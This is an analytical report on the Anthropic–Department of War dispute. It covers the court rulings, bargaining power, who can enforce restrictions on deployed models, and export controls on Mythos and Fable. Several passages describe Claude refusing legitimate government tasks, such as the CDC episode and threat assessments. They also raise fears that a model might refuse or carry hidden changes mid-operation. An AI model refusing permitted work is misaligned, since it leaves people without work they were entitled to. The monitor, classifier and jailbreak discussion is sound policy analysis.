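Anthropic's offer of some flexibility seems to have backfired. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. In his memo recommending the designation, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

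Michael's worry is still easy to understand. Under a flat prohibition, a commander at least knows in advance what the model can't be used for. Case-by-case exceptions from the vendor allow more uses, but they give the vendor a part in the decision, possibly during a battle.

By January the dispute was public. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and the press quoted Hegseth saying the Department wouldn't use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The private emails stayed polite, but the public would now notice if either side backed down.

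On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The government doesn't dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its affiliates, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

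Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

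On 3 March he signed two formal designations under different statutes, and Anthropic received notice of both the next day. It sued in two courts on 9 March. In its opening brief in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) says it didn't receive the full determination under one of the statutes until 19 March.

### Replaceable, essential and dangerous

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. A company that willfully disobeys can face criminal penalties. Trump invoked the Act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

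The Act's power to remove a safety restriction is less clear. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a compulsory order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude and that its usage policy was a regular term. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, and that companies can't escape the Act by writing restrictions into their terms. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, so neither court had to settle the question.

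Both sides claimed to have a good outside option. Hegseth had other vendors, and Amodei signalled, by offering to help move the Department off Claude, that Anthropic could do without the contract. His offers also partly addressed the fear of hold-up, since a company that helps its customer leave isn't exploiting the customer's dependence.

Lin thought the government's conduct undermined its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. An agency that feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic's software into its own systems. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here". In April the White House was discussing how the government might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

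The three descriptions can all be true if the danger was dependence on the supplier. A customer can find a model essential today, expect to replace it within six months, and worry in the meantime that the supplier will refuse to support an important operation. In that case, a contract without the restrictions would have removed the danger, and it would have made sense for Michael to keep negotiating.

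The government's lawyers weakened this explanation in California by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the Department's terms on 27 February. If that is right, the threat was also badly designed, because a company has no reason to give in to a threat it expects to be carried out anyway.

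The claim that Claude was replaceable is also questionable. Trump wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it", but in the same post he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it wasn't helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth ordered the company to keep serving the Department in the meantime.

### A penalty larger than the contract

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Hegseth was threatening much more of the company's revenue than that. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the agreement's maximum value.

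The gap was so large because Hegseth's order of 27 February barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. Google, which has its own contract with the Department, would have had to stop offering Claude to hospitals and banks through its cloud service or give up its military work. Lin called this a secondary boycott, meaning that the government punished Anthropic by forcing other companies to choose between Anthropic and the government.

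The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory authority for this part of the order. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. They could even use it as a tool to write software for that department's national security systems, unless the department separately told them not to.

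But Hegseth never withdrew the order, and the government's lawyer wouldn't agree to an injunction against it. Law firms had meanwhile warned clients that they might want to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of its business customers had contacted it with doubts and fears. Lin pointed out that the Department could enforce the order quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. An unlawful threat can therefore still do damage, since a contractor with a lot of military business may drop Claude rather than find out whether the threat is valid.

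Anthropic's figures are its own estimates, prepared for a lawsuit. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because by then her preliminary injunction of 26 March had blocked the orders and the designation she was reviewing. The widest measures lasted less than a month, which was too short to show what they would have cost.

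The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the other designation and saw less at stake. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation during the case. According to a case summary for the court, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department gets AI during a war. The narrower exclusion therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the rest.

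### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10, because it feared that foreign suppliers might tamper with military information systems. The second is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Companies challenge orders under section 4713 directly in the D.C. Circuit, so two courts considered largely the same facts.

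| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No for the majority, yes for the dissenting judge |
| Procedures the Department skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
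| Outcome for the designation | Unlawful | Upheld |

#### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin accepted that the Department may choose its own AI vendor, and she left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy another model. She ruled against the measures that went further.

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The First Amendment protects public criticism of the government, and she concluded that the government wouldn't have taken these measures without Anthropic's criticism. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and politics when they announced the measures. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The Department had worked under the same two restrictions without recording any supply chain concern, and Hegseth didn't mention a designation until after the dispute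 had become public.

She also found that the government acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief, which Michael's memo relied on, that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

The designation also didn't fit section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks. Anthropic had argued for its restrictions openly, and she didn't see stubbornness about a contract as a reason to suspect that a supplier would turn to sabotage.

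The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough. Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such discussion. Under the Department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation.

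However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's petition, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the test is what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons.

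Katsas then asked whether the Department's fear was reasonable. Claude's trained restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether contractual restrictions barred its use in an overseas military operation. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes his reasoning that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

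Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court required only that the determination be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority also held that following the skipped procedures wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. On free speech, it concluded that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for its advocacy.

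The evidence for the Department's fear was thin. The refusals at the CDC came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix them. As for the overseas operation, what appears to be the same episode began, according to Lin's order, with an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use. Still, Katsas didn't need to show that Anthropic would interfere, because a customer that has once wondered whether its software was allowed to support an operation has some reason to worry about the next one.

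Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, which she distinguished from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. In her view, the law requires malicious intent, as section 3252 does. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of such intent and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

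She also objected to the ruling's effect on other companies. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor can "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The law mainly covers information technology, so suppliers of other goods, such as boots, face little risk. But nearly every software company can change how its product behaves, and any of them might refuse a contract term.

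The majority answered the claim of malice at that hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", whatever its developer intends. Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This explains why the Department might distrust Claude, but most large AI models are just as opaque, and Anthropic differed from other developers in refusing to accept the contract term.

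#### Where the two rulings conflict

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains why courts could reject one designation and leave the other in place, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive.

The courts may disagree partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed all the government's measures against Anthropic, including Trump's order to every agency and the ban on contractors' unrelated business. The refusal of a contract term doesn't explain those measures well, since the Federal Housing Finance Agency wasn't seeking to use Claude in war. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, and the refusal is a plausible reason for that. But Lin also found the Department's section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same dispute, so the two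 courts' findings do conflict.

As a result, the Department may keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it, but Lin's injunction stops the government from enforcing the wider measures. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only if a Department contracting officer tells it to in writing. The Department had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its activities involving Anthropic.

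On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of a bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the procedures Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

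According to Foretek, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, although the same court decided all of them and they involved the same kind of dispute.

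In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

Neither side disputes that the Department may refuse to buy a restricted model, or that a company may decline military work altogether. They disagree about what the government may do, beyond refusing to buy, when a company wants to sell to the military with conditions attached.

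#### The case for state control

Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, filed what it describes as the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, one of its senior fellows, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In AFPI's view, a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

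The Department can add that it never wanted the two forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On this account, the dispute was about who decides the many borderline cases. For example, a system that shoots down approaching aircraft faster than a person can react is arguably both lethal and autonomous, and a commander who relies on it has to know beforehand that it will work. Planning an operation with several vendors' models would be even harder if each vendor had its own list of forbidden uses and interpreted it in its own way.

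Anthropic can reply that a seller's conditions aren't a veto. The Department knew about both restrictions when it started using Claude Gov, it was free to buy another model for the forbidden uses, and Anthropic had offered to help it leave. If the Department had no interest in either use, it gave up little by leaving the restrictions in place.

This reply is strongest before the customer depends on the model. After that, leaving takes months, and an unclear restriction could cause trouble during an operation. The two sides could have dealt with much of that risk in the contract, for example by defining borderline cases and promising continued service during a transition. The risk is a good reason to demand such terms or choose another vendor, but a weak reason to stop a boot maker from using Claude.

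Accountability is also less complete than AFPI suggests. Voters and Congress can only respond to uses they know about, and the military keeps much of its work secret. An official who decides a surveillance programme is lawful may not face a court or an election over it for years.

#### The case for a right to refuse

A developer has usually tested its model more thoroughly than anyone else and may know about failures the customer hasn't seen. A developer that believes its model will misidentify targets could get people killed by selling it for autonomous weapons. Amodei made this argument to the Department in January, writing that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and weren't meant to second-guess the Department's military expertise.

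The argument applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. Claude may be fully able to search through Americans' data, and Anthropic's main worry there, that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do, is a political judgment. Companies may make such judgments about their own products, but a developer has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

Other companies also have an interest in the outcome. TechNet (2026), which represents technology companies, and other trade associations supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". This is a hold-up problem in which the customer makes the threat. If a supplier can lose far more than its contract by refusing a new term, its safest course may be never to sell to the military. The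 Department would then have fewer vendors to choose from and a weaker position in later negotiations.

The government replies that a company can avoid the risk by accepting the terms or selling elsewhere. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers only the Department's own systems and contractors' work for it. A buyer should be able to reject a component it distrusts, even when somebody else installs it. Not renewing Anthropic's contract wouldn't have kept Claude out, because Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products.

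Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. But the rule she quotes exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the Department may have had a gap to fill. It could have done that by writing a ban on Claude into its contracts, without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

### What the refusal reveals about bargaining power

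In the bargaining models, a developer yields if the cost of yielding is less than the profit at stake plus the expected penalty. Anthropic stood to lose billions by refusing, but it could have refused without valuing the two restrictions at billions. If the company thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the courts would let a $2 billion loss stand, its expected loss was $200 million, no more than the ceiling on its agreement with the Department. A bet of that kind would have been reasonable, since Lin blocked the widest measures 27 days after Hegseth announced them.

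Refusing also benefited Anthropic. Claude gained users in the backlash against OpenAI's deal, and Anthropic might have lost employees if it had dropped restrictions that its founders and staff care about. Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for public relations. The files can't show how much of the refusal came from principle, commercial calculation or confidence in the courts, because all three would have led to the same decision.

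The Department was willing to go to considerable trouble to replace a model that Hegseth himself praised, over two uses that it said it didn't want. That makes sense if it cared mainly about the precedent for other vendors. Lin drew a similar conclusion from how publicly Hegseth and Trump announced the measures, which she took as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic for other AI developers and defence contractors.

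OpenAI signed its agreement on the day of the deadline. Having a substitute allowed the Department to leave, but Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost its say over what the Department did next. The bargaining models predict this outcome for a vendor with strong convictions.

The case is probably not typical. Most disputes of this kind end quietly, as the one at the CDC did, and leave no court record, so the best-documented negotiation is likely to be an unusually bitter one. If Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, a vendor that refused the same term without publishing essays or giving interviews might only have lost its contract. The injunction also came too soon to show whether Anthropic would have given in as its losses grew, or whether the Department would have returned to Anthropic when the six months ran out.

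The courts may affect the next negotiation more than either side's market position does. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the Department can credibly threaten to exclude a vendor from its entire supply chain for refusing a term, even if the vendor hasn't acted in bad faith. It can't credibly threaten the vendor's unrelated business as well if Lin's ruling survives. For a company that earns most of its money from private customers, the threat to unrelated business is much larger.

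## Technical evidence: who can enforce a restriction after deployment

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's exclusion described its power over Claude differently, but their descriptions are mostly compatible if we distinguish training a model before delivery from interfering with it afterwards. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Department of War. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model.

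### Control by deployment route

A developer usually has to see the prompts to detect a forbidden use, and it has to block the answer or switch off the model to stop one. How much of this it can do depends on how the model reaches the customer.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who runs the model | Who sees the prompts, besides the user | Who can update it or switch it off | Who can change the filters |
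|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud reseller | Developer and cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the developer if their agreement allows | Developer supplies new versions, cloud company can cut off access | Cloud company, and the developer if their agreement allows |
| Integrator's product | Developer or its cloud host | Developer or its cloud host | Integrator and whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, while the integrator can switch to another | Integrator for its own filters, the host for the rest |
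| Claude Gov on the Department's networks | The Department or its contractor, for the delivered copy | The Department and its contractors | The Department and its contractors | The Department and its contractors, using new models from Anthropic | Nobody needs to, as the monitor can't block anything |
| OpenAI's defence deployment, by its own account | Presumably OpenAI and its cloud host | OpenAI, in the cloud | OpenAI's classifiers, possibly its cleared staff | OpenAI | OpenAI |
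| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever has the hardware | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

These routes can overlap, as they do when Claude runs inside Palantir's product on a classified network.

Whoever runs the model usually has most of the other powers too. Customers that hold the weights can also alter a model's trained limits.

A developer's control over updates also depends on the deployment route. It can replace a model on its own service overnight, and customers may notice only when they get a different answer. On a closed network, the customer decides whether to install a new model the developer offers.

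### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a risk-scoring monitor. The monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see its scores, so the federal court for the Northern District of California regarded Anthropic's two remaining restrictions as purely contractual.

In a memo recommending the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that the model might contain backdoors, and that it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. But the government's record contained no technical explanation of how any of this would work. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a deployed model doesn't degrade or change on its own.

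The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its fallback argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery. This is at least technically possible, since Anthropic trains every version.

The court noted that the record didn't explain why the Department's own tests would miss a hidden change. The tests could miss a change that rarely affects the model's behavior. If a model misbehaves on one realistic prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. A refusal to help with surveillance or autonomous weapons would be much easier to find, because testers know those subjects are disputed and can write prompts about them.

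Without technical access, Anthropic would have to learn about a breach from a partner, a journalist or someone inside the government. It could then complain, go to court or withhold the next model. In the dispute over the overseas operation, Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

### What training can enforce

The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with what happens before delivery. Its opinion quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who explained that constitutional training teaches Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might resist some surveillance requests even if the contract permitted them.

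The D.C. Circuit majority held that embedding restrictions through training counts as "manipulating" Claude's design and operation under the statute, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority feared that Anthropic might use this power to block functions the Department considered "contractually authorized and necessary", as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

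The court's main technical evidence was Claude's earlier refusals of government requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The article is partisan commentary and at one point attributes the majority opinion to the dissenting judge, so its list may be unreliable. If the list is accurate, none of these tasks is in itself mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, the two uses Anthropic's contractual restrictions covered. The refusals would show that training can obstruct legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic had used training to enforce those restrictions.

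#### The refusals at the CDC

The best documented refusals occurred in 2025, when the CDC used the commercial version of Claude. The government cited them repeatedly in its briefs to the Northern District of California, but the court found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously, or even negligently.

The Department can cite this episode as a case where a government agency couldn't do its work until the supplier helped. A public health agency may be able to tolerate that delay, but a military unit might need an answer within minutes. Anthropic can point out that it hadn't decided to stop the CDC's work. It found out about the refusals afterwards and helped to remove them.

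In its account, the court doesn't say whether the refusals came from training or from a filter, and the commercial model has both. If they came from a filter, we can learn little from the episode about Claude Gov, whose monitor can't block a prompt. If they came from training, a similar refusal could occur on a closed network, where fixing it might require a new model.

#### How far the courts disagree

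The government had dropped its claim about Anthropic's access to a deployed model, so the courts don't disagree on that point. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to "push updates". Given the California evidence, such an update would have to be a replacement model, which the Department could test and reject.

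The two courts disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its contract by technical means. The California court called Anthropic "incapable" of doing so, while the D.C. Circuit's majority, as quoted by MeriTalk, called it "willing and able" to do so through training. The first description fits the copy the Department already has, and the second could fit the next version if Anthropic chose to train the two restrictions into it.

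Even then, training would be a crude way to enforce a contract. Suppose an analyst gives Claude a list of phone numbers and asks who met whom. The request may be permitted foreign intelligence work or forbidden surveillance of Americans, and the model may have no information that distinguishes the two. If one such request in a hundred is forbidden, refusing them all blocks 99 permitted requests to stop one, while answering them all leaves the restriction unenforced. Training works better for tasks that are objectionable no matter who asks, such as making a biological weapon.

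A developer also has to choose trained restrictions in advance. If a dispute arises over an operation already under way, Anthropic can't retrain the copy in use. But a restriction trained earlier could still make the model refuse during the operation, even if no one at Anthropic knew about the operation. The Department therefore had some reason to fear an unexpected refusal, but no technical reason to fear that Anthropic would suddenly shut the model down.

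At the May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government. Unpredictability is a reason to be careful about relying on Claude in a weapon system. It also casts doubt on whether Anthropic can enforce a contract precisely through training, because a developer that can't fully predict its model can't be sure the model will refuse exactly what the contract forbids.

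### OpenAI's defence deployment

OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment, safety stack and security-cleared staff give it the technical control that Anthropic lacked. According to Tillipman, OpenAI also says it can run and update its own classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden) and check independently whether anyone has crossed its red lines.

Cloud-only access would rule out some uses. For example, a drone that has lost its connection can't consult a model in a data centre. An operator could still use the model to choose targets before the drone takes off, so OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and staff to prevent that.

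Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on offer, because a filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens. But a classifier has some of the same difficulties as a trained refusal. It can probably detect a request to direct a weapon more easily than it can determine whether a search of phone records is lawful. Cleared staff could ask about the context, if the Department lets them see the requests and answers their questions.

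Outsiders can verify very little of this. They have OpenAI's description and the published extracts, but not the redacted section on system oversight. Several facts would settle how much control OpenAI has:

- whether its classifiers can block a request or only flag it
- whether the Department can override them or order OpenAI to change them
- which prompts the cleared staff can see, and how soon
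- whether OpenAI can suspend access without the Department's consent

Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," which suggests that the staff in the loop advise the Department but can't veto an operation. Classifiers could still stop a request automatically. The Department could answer most questions about who can enforce a restriction without revealing anything about its operations. An independent auditor with clearance could also test whether the classifiers work.

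### Keeping the model replaceable

A customer can also protect itself by making sure no single model is essential. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a military system in which commercial models do the analysis and the state controls everything around them. The paper uses "decision sovereignty" to mean the state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, when models change, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who approves the final action.

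They argue that a supplier can limit a military's choices without intending to. It may train the model to refuse some requests, change or withdraw the model, or leave the customer unable to work out why the model refused a request. Officials may also get so used to a model's limits that they stop asking for anything outside them.

In the proposed design, a request passes through six layers:

1. An input layer records where the data came from and how reliable they are.
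2. One or more models analyse the data and return results in a common format.
3. State-owned software, which the paper calls the orchestration layer, chooses the models and turns to a fallback when one is unavailable or restricted.
4. A further layer applies the state's own rules and sends some results to human reviewers.
5. An authorised person or institution approves any action with serious consequences.
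6. A log records the model, its version, the prompts, the rules that applied and any human intervention.

Software written for one supplier's answer format may fail with another's. The common format lets the state replace the model in the second layer without changing the other five layers. Allied countries could also use different models behind the same interface. Wei and Shu want buyers to ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

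#### What it would cost

The paper contains no cost figures, but the state would have to pay to build and maintain the surrounding software and to license, clear and test at least one spare model. A common format may leave out features that only the best model offers. Human checkpoints also take time, which would be a problem for a system that has to shoot down an approaching missile.

Whether a spare model is worth paying for depends on how likely the state is to lose its main one. Suppose the main model is worth 100 a year and takes six months to replace. If the supplier withdraws it, the state loses 50 without a spare, or 6 with a spare worth 88 a year. If the state expects this to happen once every ten years, the spare saves 4.4 a year on average. The spare is worth buying if it costs less than 4.4 a year, or somewhat more if it also improves the state's bargaining position.

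In the earlier bargaining example, the customer would accept a restriction that cost it up to 17. A replaceable design that cut the switching cost from 5 to 1 would lower that limit only to 13, because it would make leaving easier without improving the rival's model.

#### What it hasn't demonstrated

State-owned software can add restrictions to a model, but it can't by itself remove a refusal the developer trained into the model. It can only send the request to another model or to a person. If every suitable model refuses the same request, switching models doesn't help, and the state lacks the control over refusals that the definition of decision sovereignty requires.

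The design also does more to protect the state from its suppliers than to protect the public from the state. It requires human approval before lethal action, which overlaps with Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, but the state controls that rule and could relax it. The design has no equivalent rule against mass surveillance. People who trust the military's own oversight will see this as democratic control, while those who don't will see it as removing a check on the state.

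Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment. They present the design as a public version of a system called the Energetic Paradigm, whose internal methods they keep secret, so outsiders can't test the full system. Shu's listed affiliation is an institute of the same name, so Wei and Shu may have an interest in the system's adoption.

The paper calls for measures of how well a system survives a change of model, whether its rules keep working, and whether its logs stay complete. It leaves open how the design would perform if communications were poor, an adversary used deception or a cloud service failed. A military exercise could test some of this by withdrawing the main model without warning and comparing the speed and quality of the work before and after.

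## Case comparison: conditions imposed with few and with many substitutes

The bargaining models predict that suppliers will get their way more often when their customers have few alternatives. Six cases from 2022 to 2026 roughly fit this prediction, though in one of them a government order overrode the bargaining positions of both the supplier and its customers.

### Few substitutes: Mythos and Astra

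On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure, and some government agencies also had it. They could use Mythos to find and patch flaws before attackers found them.

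This restriction determined who could be a customer, unlike a usage policy, which limits what customers may do. Anthropic soon wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, and the White House objected. Officials cited security, but some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the newcomers without slowing down the government's own use. As a customer, the government therefore had an interest in keeping other customers out. White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, had also speculated that Anthropic kept the release small partly because it was short of computing power, in which case the restriction wasn't purely a safety measure.

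Mythos also leaked when a small group in a private online forum got into it on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

The general public had to wait about two months. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has much the same capabilities but adds safeguards against misuse. It kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, for selected organisations. By then, OpenAI's and Google's best models were also getting very good at finding software flaws. But Anthropic had also used the time to build and test Fable's safeguards, so competition may not be why it released a model to the public.

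The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted longer. At the end of August, Anthropic still offered it only through Project Glasswing, its programme for approved organisations (Tunguz, 2026, *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*). By September, OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-6 Astra, but restricted it similarly. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber functions. The version OpenAI sells more widely refuses advanced cyber requests.

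So a customer that Anthropic turned away couldn't simply go to OpenAI. In the earlier example with two vendors, each gains by dropping a restriction that the other keeps. Neither did so here, probably because both feared what attackers could do with the models and had to deal with the same government. In June, OpenAI had already limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

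An open-weight model could end this arrangement, because its developer can't choose who uses it. If such models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, as Epoch AI estimates, an unrestricted equivalent of the April preview would have been due in October or November. The estimated lag is an average, so the wait for any particular capability could be much shorter or longer.

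### A third party with power over both sides

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or prompt it in a way that defeats its safeguards. Amazon and other companies had warned it of this, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other models, including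 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the order removed one source of a capability that remained widely available.

#### The legal basis

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

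- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground fits badly, because the order applied to every foreigner in the world, Canadians and Britons included.

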